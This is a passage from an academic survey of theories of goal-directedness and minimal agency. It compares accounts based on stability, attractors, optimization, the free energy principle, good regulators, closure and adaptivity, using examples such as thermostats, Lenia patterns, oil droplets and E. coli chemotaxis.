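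Nagel therefore added a third condition, that the variables governing the behaviour must be independent. Two variables are independent in his sense if, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the other. A pendulum fails this condition because the angle of the bob determines the force that pulls it back. For a one-kilogram bob, gravity's pull along the arc is about 1.7 newtons at ten degrees from the vertical and about 3.4 newtons at twenty. In a room with a thermostat, the heater corrects the temperature. The laws of physics allow the heater to be on or off at any temperature, so the thermostat seems to pass.

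However, a working thermostat does not let the heater vary independently of the room's temperature, since it turns the heater on when the room is cold. Nagel later answered that we should ignore any link the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms spun by a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

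Bedau works through six versions of Nagel's condition and rejects them all. If a system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the blood. The marble in the bowl still qualifies under the version that sets aside the system's own link, because Bedau argues that shattering the bowl breaks the connection between the marble's position and the force that pushes it back, just as unhitching the governor does for the engine.

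This last objection seems hasty. Cutting the thermostat's wire leaves a heater that can be on or off at any temperature, whereas shattering the bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. One could therefore require that the compensating part still have its own range of states when disconnected. The marble and the simple pendulum fail this requirement, while the thermostat, the governor and the kidneys pass. But so does a pendulum with an electromagnet that a sensor strengthens whenever the bob strays. The improved condition usefully separates regulators from things that merely settle, but it does not distinguish a thermostat from a woodpecker hunting for grubs.

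Bedau thinks that no condition on a system's dynamics will work, because what the marble lacks is value. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like hollow. The marble moves exactly as it did before, but now its movement is good for the animal, and it belongs to a goal-directed system. If so, no description of how the marble returns to the bottom can settle whether its behaviour has a goal. The diagnosis needs an account of which things can benefit, though. Bedau holds that water is good for a plant but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs a continual inflow of water. He says that explaining the difference would take a theory of value, which he does not offer. (The enactive argument from precariousness tries to supply one, but it needed a further premise of its own.)

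Others accept Nagel's two marks as signs of goal-directedness but not of agency. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, but deny that it is an agent, because the gravitational field that directs it lies outside it. Similarly, a swimmer carried away from the shore by a rip current is not moving as an agent, but if the same person swims out to escape some noisy children, their own wants direct the movement. This is a sensible way to stop stability from implying agency, but it depends heavily on what counts as inside the system. A thermostat is outside the heater it controls, but both are inside the house, so whether the system directs itself depends on whether we take the system to be the heater or the house.

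The marks may also exclude too much. Tugby (2024) argues that attempts to reduce goal-directedness to something simpler face much the same difficulties as attempts to reduce dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is fragile, although it would not break if dropped. Similarly, a heat-seeking missile is directed at its target even if a jammer would stop it from correcting its course the moment the target turned. Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a kind of disposition and needs no reduction.

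### Goals as attractors

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, restates the older approach in terms of dynamical systems. On this account, a goal is an attractor far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Plasticity means that many starting points in the attractor's basin lead to the same outcome, and persistence means that the system compensates for any disturbance that does not push it out of the basin. Heylighen argues that such attractors tend to arise in complex reaction networks, where they form self-maintaining organizations, and that these organizations are a model of the first goal-directed systems.

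The restriction to systems far from equilibrium excludes the marble, which uses no energy to stay where it is. One might think of the energy that other systems use to maintain their state as a primitive form of effort.

But something without a goal can also use energy to stay stable. In a pendulum clock, a falling weight drives a mechanism that gives the pendulum a small push on every swing. The pendulum settles into a steady swing of, say, three degrees, and returns to it if someone damps the swing or pushes the pendulum harder. The clock therefore has an attractor far from equilibrium, with a basin that begins at the smallest swing that still works the mechanism. It is hard to see how a falling weight could give the pendulum a goal of its own. A flame also satisfies Heylighen's definition, and unlike the clock, a wildfire can burn steadily without a maker who intended it to.

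Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, acknowledge that flames and convection cells maintain themselves, but say they are much less resilient than living things. Organisms have acquired negative feedback, reserves of resources, and several ways of producing the same substance. A candle flame is much less resilient than an organism, but this is less obvious for Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that astronomers have followed since the nineteenth century and that has absorbed many smaller storms in that time. Heylighen and colleagues would presumably reply that the storm copes with only a few kinds of disturbance and has none of the mechanisms that cells use. That may well be right, but both the storm and a bacterium have attractors, so the mechanisms would then be what separates them.

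Two other accounts add a form of closure to the attractor, which gives it its status as a goal. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, point out that a single self-organizing process tends to undermine itself, as a flame does by burning up its wax. They describe how such processes can be linked so that each produces the conditions that support and limit the other, which holds this tendency in check. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors, which fits how animals stop eating when they are full. They place these attractors within a network of means and ends that connects them to the organism's self-maintenance.

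Research on simulated patterns shows how easy it is to describe attractors as having goals. Lenia is a relative of the Game of Life in which squares can take any value between 0 and 1. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) placed four moving Lenia patterns in ten environments, starting each pattern in 360 directions. They covered parts of each environment so that no information from those parts reached the squares nearby. Three of the patterns tended to turn away from the covered parts, while the fourth usually died on meeting them. Cool and colleagues call this avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, and suggest that the patterns change direction to achieve a more fundamental goal, preserving their shape.

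Cool and colleagues also describe each pattern as an attractor, which explains much of the result without assuming that the pattern has a goal. Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, so nothing returns a pattern to its old heading after its shape has recovered. Similarly, a marble knocked out of place in a ring-shaped groove rolls back to the bottom of the groove, but often at a different point on the ring. This symmetry does not explain why the patterns turn *away*. To explain that, the researchers tested small covered patches all over each pattern's body and found that a patch on the right flank generally turned it left, and vice versa. Large turns followed only long recoveries in which the shape was badly distorted, so the patterns that turned most sharply had come close to being destroyed. Someone can use the maps of these effects to predict where a pattern will go next without attributing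 fear to it.

### Optimization without an agent

Researchers in agent foundations have the same problem defining "optimization". A common idea is that something optimizes a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would have been without that thing. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan objects that, by this definition, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle. He also gives the example of his own liver. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would raise his bank balance much. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Filan does not propose a definition, but he thinks a good one would have to take into account how a system works internally.

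Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead looks at how the whole system changes over time. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a broad basin into a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The capped bottle fails because spilled water does not return to it. A satellite in orbit also fails, since a push leaves it in a different orbit. A growing tree and a team of people building a house both pass.

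A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, and he includes it deliberately. He says that optimizing systems form a larger class than goal-directed agents, and he does not claim that the ball wants to be at the bottom or that anything in the valley is trying to put it there. The definition is meant to pick out systems that can reliably push the world into a particular state, whether or not they contain an identifiable agent. To distinguish systems within this class, Flint asks, among other things, whether a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on, and whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target. A robot that pushes the ball to a spot set by its program meets both criteria well, while a ball in a valley meets them poorly.

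Arguing that a structure is an agent because it has a broad basin and a small target would therefore misuse Flint's definition. The one-variable model of a self-sustaining structure has both, but so does the ball in treacle that obeys the same equation.

Whether a target is small also depends on how one counts the possible states. Suppose that 100 gas molecules move freely in a box, and let the target be that between 40 and 60 of them are in the left half. From any starting arrangement, the gas soon reaches the target and returns to it after a disturbance. If one counts the possible ways of assigning molecules to the two halves, about 96 percent of them are already in the target, so the gas hardly optimizes anything. But if one records only *how many* molecules are on the left, the target covers 21 of the 101 possible numbers and looks fairly small, even though the gas behaves the same way.

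### Minimizing surprise

The free energy principle is an attempt to derive agent-like behaviour from stability. It uses *surprisal*, which is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability (or probability density) of finding the system in state x over the long run. States the system rarely visits have high surprisal. According to the principle, a system that persists will look as if it is acting to keep its surprisal low.

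A very simple case shows how much this implies. Let x be the position of a small particle in a thick liquid, with a spring pulling it towards zero and molecules knocking it about at random. In suitable units, it follows

dx = −x dt + √2 dW,

where −x dt is the pull of the spring and √2 dW stands for the random knocks. In the long run, the pull inwards and the spreading outwards cancel at every point, which gives dp/dx = −x·p. The solution is the standard normal curve,

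p(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π).

The surprisal is therefore x²/2 plus a constant of about 0.92. Its slope at x is x. The spring pulls the particle at a rate of −x, straight down that slope, so the particle "minimizes its surprise".

Only the pull of the spring lowers the particle's surprisal, while the knocks raise it on average. A particle that starts at 3 has a surprisal of 5.42, which falls to an average of 1.96 after one unit of time and eventually to 1.42. But a particle that starts at 0 has a surprisal of 0.92, which rises to an average of 1.42. The same calculation shows that the drift runs down the slope of the surprisal in any system with one variable and constant noise of this kind, provided the probabilities settle down with no net flow in either direction. Saying that such a system minimizes surprise just restates that it has a steady state.

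Nave objects that the free energy principle describes people by a kind of stability that pendulums also have. She traces the idea to Ashby, who defined survival as keeping certain essential variables within limits and accepted that pendulums meet this definition. Ashby wanted to remove purpose from the explanation of behaviour, and he thought a pendulum and a person differed only in complexity. Free energy theorists use the same kind of stability but describe it with words such as "imperative" and "inference". Nave argues that they must either treat talk of agents as a useful fiction or accept that pendulums are agents too. She also doubts that organisms have steady states of the required kind. A person may reliably drink coffee every day for a few weeks, but people's habits change over a lifetime.

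In one of the two defences Nave describes, Friston, Wiese and Hobson argue that simple systems can only be described *as if* they were making inferences, while genuine inference requires a system to take account of future events and of things that might have happened. Later work similarly grades goal-directedness by how far into the future a system's model reaches. This rules out the particle on its spring. But the distinction then depends on the depth of the model, which gives an odd ranking, since a chess program that looks twenty moves ahead would seem to outrank a bacterium. Nave's own objection is that this defence makes the difference between living and non-living things a matter of degree and of convenient description.

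The other defence appeals to the fact that organisms stay out of equilibrium, and tries to describe this as a special kind of steady state. Nave thinks it does not succeed, and the particle suggests why. Add a second variable y and a rotation at speed ω:

dx = (−x + ωy) dt + √2 dW₁

dy = (−y − ωx) dt + √2 dW₂

The long-run probabilities are the same for any ω, because the rotation moves the particle between points of equal surprisal. But unless ω is zero, the particle circles the centre on average, which requires a supply of energy. A speck of dust that a laser traps in a gently stirred liquid would behave roughly this way. It has a steady state out of equilibrium, but stirring the liquid does not make it any more of an agent.

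Friston and colleagues have since classified systems more finely. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023) distinguishes inert particles from active ones, and ordinary particles from "strange" ones, which can be described as inferring their own actions. Only strange particles have apparent autonomy or agency, so the principle does not make everything an agent. The classification depends on which parts of a system influence which others, as well as on the existence of a steady state. But this account of agency is still about how a system can be described, which is the first of Nave's two options.

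### What a good regulator shows

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this were true of everything that stays stable, stability would at least imply something like knowledge. But their proof covered only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general result, but they define a model differently.

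The model consists of an agent and an environment, both of which change in discrete steps. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the action changes the environment, the environment sends back a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer then chooses a *good set*, G, of combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a *good regulator* if some set R of combined states lies entirely within G and the pair never leaves R once it is in it.

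A thermostat makes this concrete. Suppose that a room warms by one degree per minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. After each change, the thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is 19 or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. Let success mean staying between 19 and 21. From "on, 19", the pair goes through

(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

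and so on forever. These four combinations are R, and the thermostat is a good regulator.

Virgo and colleagues then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with it. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. This is more than a label because the beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and that the heater was on would expect 20 or 21 next. If the thermostat then read 21, they would conclude that the room was at 21, which is consistent with the thermostat's new belief of "20 or 21". (The new belief is vaguer than it could be, but the definition allows an agent to forget.) By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, for given G and R, if and only if one can interpret it as having beliefs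 that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

The theorem also applies to a system that regulates its own state, as an animal regulates its body temperature, and the beliefs are still about the environment. But it applies to a doorstop too, which has just one state and does nothing. The doorstop's only "belief", which never changes, is that the world is somewhere in R. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and doubt that one should take it seriously. A detective, whose states change as they follow up clues and rule out suspects, is at the other extreme. There is not yet a measure of where a given system falls between the two.

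The definition also treats the agent and the environment almost symmetrically, as Virgo and colleagues point out. One could equally say that the room regulates the heater. On that reading, the room "believes" that the heater is on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and is unsure at 20. The mathematics does not determine which of the two is the agent. According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer has to choose what to count as the agent, what it is supposed to be trying to do, and how. The theorem therefore cannot show that something is an agent, because one must already treat it as an agent to apply the theorem.

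### Whether closure supplies a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) consider four conditions for agency that are common in the literature: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adapts its behaviour in light of that goal. They argue that one can check each condition only relative to a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

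A person feeling their way with a stick has at least two plausible boundaries, one of which includes the stick. Whether a system counts as the source of its actions can depend on which causal variables the model includes. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be interpreted as having that temperature as its goal. When researchers try to infer a goal from behaviour, the hypothesis that the system is indifferent to everything always fits. A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

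Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar view by examining an existing measure of goal-directedness. The measure scores a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If a stone replaces the mouse, it cannot move, so whatever it does is the best it can do. The measure may be able to exclude the stone, since goals that a system cannot affect do not raise its score. A mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns is harder to deal with. It is also unclear how finely to specify a goal, because the same run through the maze is consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

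These arguments show that one needs to make some commitments before calling something an agent, but not that all commitments are equally good, although Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary. Whether a whale is a fish depends on how one classifies animals, but there are good reasons to classify by descent rather than by shape. The comparison with physics also supports their case only in part. A passenger's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, and some quantities are the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules and no formal proof, leaving both to future work. They also leave open how to choose a frame.

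Closure is an obvious way to make that choice. The boundary would enclose the parts and processes that depend on one another, and an action would come from the system if those parts brought it about. For the norm, Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might be all the states in which the system still exists. This set has an advantage over others because choosing the system also fixes the norm. Anyone who asks whether *this system* is an agent must already have some idea of when it exists and when it has gone.

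If the norm is continued existence, holding the room near 20 degrees no longer counts as the thermostat's goal, because the thermostat survives any temperature that an ordinary room reaches, whether or not the heater works. This puts it in the same category as the doorstop and as a rock, which remains a rock without doing anything. A bacterium is different because it soon stops existing if it fails to find food.

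The frame still depends on an investigator's choice of phenomenon and timescale, as the river valley showed. A more serious problem is that it includes things that do not seem to be agents. A flame depends on its own activity as much as a bacterium does, and its state varies with its surroundings, so the "beliefs" that the theorem assigns to it need not be trivial. A glider qualifies for similar reasons. A strict enough definition of closure can exclude the flame, but neither case depends on the observer choosing a silly goal. If existence is the norm, the flame and the glider have a norm as well grounded as the bacterium's.

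The frame also implies that winning is not a chess program's goal, because the program's existence does not depend on it. This implication was disputed from the start, and the frame does not settle the dispute. The argument about when a system exists explains why survival is a natural norm to start from, but not why a system could not have other norms.

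## From self-maintenance to agency

Many who think closure is necessary for agency deny that it is sufficient, which lets them exclude flames and gliders. They say an agent must also act in ways that affect its own maintenance, but they disagree about what this requires.

### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from an everyday description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this description and hold that together they are necessary and sufficient for agency.

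*Individuality* requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails this requirement because only the container keeps it together. A "workplace" made up of a desk, a lamp and some papers also fails, because it is a unit only for the people who use it. A living cell meets the requirement because it makes its own parts, including the membrane around them.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires a system to be a source of activity. One might take this to mean that the system supplies the energy for what happens, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements of its wings. One might instead check whether changes in the system statistically predict later changes in its surroundings. But apart from a split second at the start, someone who dives off a cliff moves much like someone who falls off it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask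 for less. An agent must sometimes change the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. In simplified notation, they write

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E),

where S is the state of the system and E that of its environment. Both equations depend on background conditions, some of which, p, the system can change for a time:

Δp = H(S).

Sugar diffusing through a cell membrane illustrates the difference between undergoing an exchange and controlling it. If the concentration is 5 outside and 3 inside, sugar enters at the rate P·(5 − 3), where P is the membrane's permeability. With P = 1, the rate is 2. The rate depends equally on both concentrations, so neither side is acting on the other. But if the cell closes half of its channels, it lowers P to 0.5 and the rate to 1, while the surroundings make no corresponding change. A cell undergoing passive osmosis fails the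 asymmetry condition because it does not control the flow, even if the flow benefits it. A kitten warmed by its mother also fails, because the mother drives the exchange.

*Normativity* requires a system to regulate its exchanges according to a norm that comes from its own organization. A person with Parkinson's disease is a clearly bounded individual and supplies the energy for their tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they follow no norm of the person's own.

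The full definition combines these conditions. A system is an agent with respect to a particular kind of exchange with its environment if and only if it is a network of interdependent processes that would each run down in isolation, and it modulates that exchange in a way that helps maintain some of those processes. The processes can be habits or patterns of neural activity as well as chemical reactions, so Barandiaran and colleagues do not think agency requires a metabolism. The modulation only has to help maintain some of the processes, so lighting a cigarette could count as an action because it helps maintain the habit of smoking, even though it harms the smoker's body.

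Taken literally, this definition might include a flame, because its draught changes how oxygen reaches it and so helps it keep burning. One could reply that the draught is part of the ordinary exchange between the flame and the air, not a change in the conditions of that exchange. However, Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that their account of modulation is incomplete and that it can be unclear which changes count as modulation. Securely excluding the flame requires a stricter condition.

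### Responding to danger

Di Paolo had already proposed adaptivity in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). Autopoiesis alone does not make a narrow escape any different from comfortable survival, since a system either keeps its organization or loses it. Adaptivity adds this difference. When an adaptive system is close enough to the limit of its viability, it distinguishes changes that move it towards the limit from changes that move it away, and it acts to reverse the harmful ones.

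The one-variable model of a self-sustaining structure shows what a structure gains by adjusting its self-drive. With a fixed self-drive of 2.5 and no outside drive, a structure at x = 0.6 grows back to 2, but it starts at a rate of only about 0.06, compared with 0.25 for a structure at 1. The self-drive does not change as a structure nears the border at 0.5, and a structure at 0.45 dies out. If the structure instead raises its self-drive to 3 whenever x is below 0.7, the border moves down to about 0.38. The structure at 0.45 then recovers, and the one at 0.6 grows about three times as fast as before.

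But a self-drive whose strength depends on x is another function of x. Someone who could observe only x could not tell whether the structure had responded to danger or simply had a wider basin of attraction. Adaptivity, like closure, therefore depends on mechanism. To show it, one has to find something that registers the danger and something that changes as a result.

Bickhard draws a similar line between a candle flame and a bacterium. He calls the flame *self-maintenant* because it helps create the conditions for its own burning. But it has only one way of doing this, and it cannot look for more wax when the wax runs low. The bacterium is *recursively self-maintenant* because it switches between swimming straight and tumbling, depending on which will help maintain it. A thermostat also switches, but its switching does not help maintain the thermostat.

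Di Paolo, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, expresses the same idea by describing an action as a sequence of phases. The system senses a harmful trend, a mechanism starts, the trend reverses, and the mechanism stops, whereas the flame's draught has no such phases.

Researchers disagree about what should do the regulating. Bich and others who work on closure of constraints look for a regulatory subsystem that is distinct from the processes it controls. Barandiaran and colleagues warn that a subsystem with a fixed norm, independent of the agent's current state, is no better than an external constraint. A distinct subsystem can meet both requirements if the rest of the system can influence its norm. Bacteria are a test case for whether that influence exists.

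### Three recent proposals

López-Díaz and Gershenson set a higher threshold for agency. They define autonomy as a system's internal regeneration of its own constraints, and goal-directedness as maintenance that favours viability. Agency begins only when the system also modulates its exchanges with its surroundings in anticipation. A system anticipates if its present state and traces of its past influence what happens next before a disturbance has fully developed, which doesn't require a separate predicting device. On this view, a cell that repaired damage only after it occurred would be autonomous and goal-directed but not an agent.

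*E. coli* provides an example of anticipation. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) reports that when the temperature rises, the bacterium suppresses its genes for respiration before oxygen runs out. This makes sense for a cell entering a mammal's gut, where it encounters warmth first and a lack of oxygen soon after.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also hold that anticipation is already implicit in the kind of closure that living things have. A cell's parts act, wear out and get replaced on different timescales, so what the cell builds now affects what it can do later. If anticipation required only this, every cell would anticipate and the condition would add nothing to closure. Anticipation must therefore also require the cell to modulate its exchanges with its surroundings. This is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues already require, with an added demand about timing. Yet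 López-Díaz and Gershenson group the 2009 definition with accounts that treat adaptive self-stabilization as enough, and object that these accounts would also admit flames and thermostats. The objection has some force for flames, but it is unfair for thermostats because their parts do not run down without one another.

Horibe and Suzuki instead base agency on a loop between two levels of description. In *internal coarse-graining*, a system compresses many microscopic details into a few variables of its own. In a swimming bacterium, for example, the level of one signalling protein summarizes the state of many receptors. In *downward causation*, those variables restrict what the microscopic parts do, without adding a new physical force, as the protein's level constrains the motion of the flagella. Horibe and Suzuki call a system an agent if and only if it has such a loop and its organization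 is not an externally imposed design. A Watt governor has feedback but is not an agent by this definition, because it doesn't compress information.

They describe two gaps that accompany agency. The *internal gap* is the difference between the state a system anticipates through its own dynamics and the state that occurs. The system uses this difference as an error signal. The gap can persist when regulation fails, as in an anxiety disorder, so a system that regulates itself badly can still be an agent. The *external gap* is the difference between the system's dynamics and an observer's model of them. For example, an observer may describe a bacterium as following a fixed rule for climbing gradients, but the bacterium may reorganize when conditions change.

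The external gap seems to be the weakest part of this proposal. If biologists came to understand a bacterium completely, the gap would close, but the bacterium would still be an agent. Horibe and Suzuki see this problem and say that how the dynamics arose would matter even if the model matched them. But then the origin of the organization distinguishes agents, and the gap is at best a symptom. They propose to disturb a bacterium's environment and check whether the bacterium preserves its metabolism by reorganizing in ways that no fixed model captures. This test has a similar weakness, because a fixed model can include rules for reorganizing.

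Some of their evidence also concerns lineages. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, populations of *E. coli* evolved a weaker link between their responses to the two. After 1,400 generations in the dark, a line of fruit flies had lost the function of some light-receptor genes. No individual bacterium or fly revised its own organization in these experiments.

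*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) requires a usable action channel in addition to maintenance. The paper measures this channel by *empowerment*, which is how much information, in bits, a system's choice of actions can transmit to the later state of the outside world. Only actions that the system has the resources to take count. If a system has two actions that always lead to two different outcomes, its empowerment over one step is 1 bit. If each action leads to the other action's outcome 10 percent of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. A system with only one possible action has zero empowerment, however much it moves.

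Tsiokos simulated a small system that moves around a ring, suffers random damage and repairs itself from a limited budget. To measure maintenance, he counted the states from which the system could stay within safe limits whatever chance events occurred. The full model had 64 such states. Its control, measured as median empowerment over two steps, was 1.66 bits. Without repair, it had no such states. When he instead made the effect of a move independent of its timing, all 64 states remained but empowerment fell to 1.12 bits. Maintenance and control can therefore vary separately, at least in this model.

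His third measure, meant to show whether a system keeps a stable identity while hidden details change, is less convincing. In one experiment, repair improves the score from the worst possible to the best, but in the comparison just described, the version without repair scores better than the full model.

Tsiokos also describes a "schedule trap". Suppose an outside clock determines where a system goes. If the modeller mistakenly treats the clock's signal as the system's action, the calculation gives 1 bit of empowerment, even though the system controls nothing. The calculation cannot reveal the mistake, because the modeller has to specify the actions in advance. Tsiokos acknowledges this limitation, and also that his account leaves out norms, so a system could have a great deal of control without having any aim.

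The accounts therefore classify some possible systems differently. If an organism maintained itself but also made well-controlled movements that contributed nothing to any of its processes, Tsiokos's conditions would count it as an agent with respect to those movements, while Barandiaran and colleagues' would not. A cell that regulated its membrane only in response to present conditions might satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but not López-Díaz and Gershenson's. López-Díaz and Gershenson would accept an engineered exact copy of a bacterium if it regenerated its own constraints and anticipated future conditions, whereas Horibe and Suzuki would first need to decide whether a copied organization counts as an imposed one. That distinction seems like the wrong basis for agency, since the copy and the original would do exactly the same things for the same present reasons.

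### Beads and droplets

Moreno argues in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* that paradoxical cases of minimal agents can be understood only in light of how the living world produced agents. Non-living systems are still useful because they separate features that organisms combine.

In *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) applied a voltage to conducting beads in a viscous medium. The beads formed a tree that moved somewhat like a worm. Over time, the tree shifted towards arrangements with lower electrical resistance, which let more current through and dissipated energy faster. It moved to places where it received more energy, and it re-formed after damage. In *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020) liken such behaviour to that of organisms.

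The tree has some claim to individuality because its arrangement carries the current and the electrical forces hold that arrangement together. It does not make its beads, but a flame does not make its wax either. Normativity is harder to establish. More energy might be good for the tree, or the tree might simply tend toward it, as a ball rolls downhill.

An experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the strongest current in the dish were strong enough to break the tree apart. A tree that merely settled where resistance was lowest would still move into that current, but one that regulated itself to survive would stop short of it. Bacteria can do something similar. Horibe and Suzuki note that when the sugars and amino acids that normally attract *E. coli* are concentrated enough to threaten its water balance or acidity, it moves away from them.

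Self-propelled droplets are a clearer case of activity without self-maintenance. A droplet of oil in water can propel itself when chemical activity at its surface is uneven. In one common type, the oil gradually dissolves into soapy water, which both moves the droplet and shrinks it. The movement does not replace the lost oil.

Brancazio (2023), in *Interactive agential dynamics*, would still call the droplet an agent in a minimal sense, because it generates its own activity and is not entirely controlled by outside forces. This definition is meant to let researchers study interactions without first deciding which individuals have minds or goals. The group behaviour of droplets shows why that might be useful. In experiments that Brancazio describes, droplets between two close walls formed bands that soon scattered. When the walls were farther apart, the bands were stable, and a band could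 pass through another moving the opposite way and re-form. With one wall removed, the droplets either moved like a school of fish or gathered in small, loose groups, depending on whether water or air replaced the wall. Starving *E. coli* also gather in bands around the edge of a dish, so a striking collective pattern is poor evidence that its members have goals.

As a criterion for agency, however, Brancazio's definition is too broad. It would include a firework rocket, which also carries its own energy and uses it to move. Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude both the rocket and the droplet because their activity doesn't help to maintain them.

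Giving droplets a standard of success does not solve the problem if someone else sets it. Grant's *Evolution in Oil Droplets* describes an experiment with more than 200 types of droplet made from four chemicals. The researchers scored the droplets on their behaviour in dishes of water and used the scores to direct how the mixtures evolved. A droplet could therefore score higher than another without being any better at staying in existence.

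### Gliders and Lenia patterns

A glider in the Game of Life cannot be adaptive. Because nothing counts as a damaged glider, it cannot register that it is close to breaking down. Some surroundings change its direction or turn it into its mirror image, but these changes are not responses to danger.

The glider also lacks a usable action channel, and comparing it with a bacterium suggests how to identify such a channel without relying entirely on the modeller's choice of actions. If an experimenter changes the level of a signalling protein in a bacterium, the cell will swim differently but stay alive, whereas switching off any square of a glider destroys it. One could therefore require an action channel to depend on internal states that can vary while the system survives. The glider fails this test because it has no alternatives for anything in it to choose among.

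Lenia patterns do better because their squares take continuous values, so a pattern can be distorted and still recover. In the experiments by Cool and colleagues, the three patterns that turned away from covered regions did so in different ways. *Orbium* begins to turn when a covered region comes within the range its squares respond to, before any of its body is covered, and it turns more sharply as it gets closer. A second pattern sometimes meets a covered region head-on, collapses into a pulsating shape and re-emerges travelling in the opposite direction, while a third skirts the edges of covered regions.

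The Orbium's behaviour fits much of Di Paolo's definition, since its response depends on how close the danger is and reduces that danger. The second pattern even seems to switch between ways of maintaining itself. But Cool and colleagues explain the turns by the same dynamics that restore the pattern's shape. In their tests with small covered patches, the places on the body where a patch caused a large turn lay next to those where it was fatal or where the pattern failed to recover. The fourth pattern usually dies before it can turn, because most of its front edge is fatally sensitive to covered regions. Cool and colleagues stress that the turns need not have been away from danger.

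The lucky origin of a response doesn't by itself count against agency, because the first useful response in any living cell may also have been lucky. A more serious objection is that nothing in a Lenia pattern seems to detect danger separately from being affected by it. The missing information distorts the pattern, which turns as it recovers. A boat that waves push away from a reef also avoids danger without responding to it. The bacterium, by contrast, has receptors that detect a chemical before the chemical helps or harms it.

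It is also not straightforward to judge whether a disturbed pattern is still the same individual. To decide when a pattern had recovered, Cool and colleagues took 5,400 snapshots of its undisturbed form and sorted the values of its active squares from highest to lowest. They counted any later state with a similar enough list as the same pattern, and based the permitted variation on the pattern's normal behaviour. The measure ignores where the squares are, so two different shapes could have the same list, but the researchers report that they could still reliably tell survival from death, unlimited growth or a change of form.

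### Whose norm does a bacterium follow?

*E. coli* meets the individuality criterion more clearly than any of these systems, and it swims by its own effort. But the usual account of how it finds food leaves unclear whose norm the bacterium follows.

When receptors on the cell bind certain sugars and amino acids, they reduce the activity of an enzyme that adds phosphate groups to a signalling protein, CheY. Phosphorylated CheY makes the flagellar motors reverse, which causes the cell to tumble, so a rise in the attractive chemical leads to fewer tumbles and longer runs. A slower process then resets the receptors' sensitivity, so the cell responds to changes in concentration and not simply to high levels. It does not need information about its location. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium's environment amounts, for the bacterium, to the rise and fall of a single quantity.

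None of these steps requires the cell to be able to use the chemical. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly metabolize. Even mutants that could not metabolize the sugar galactose swam towards it. He also found that some chemicals that *E. coli* readily metabolizes do not attract it.

One might conclude that the receptors follow a fixed norm of their own, such as "approach galactose", regardless of what the rest of the cell needs. By Barandiaran and colleagues' standard, the receptors would then be like an external constraint, and the swimming would not be an action of the cell. Their table of examples lists only a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, so it does not show whether they would accept this conclusion.

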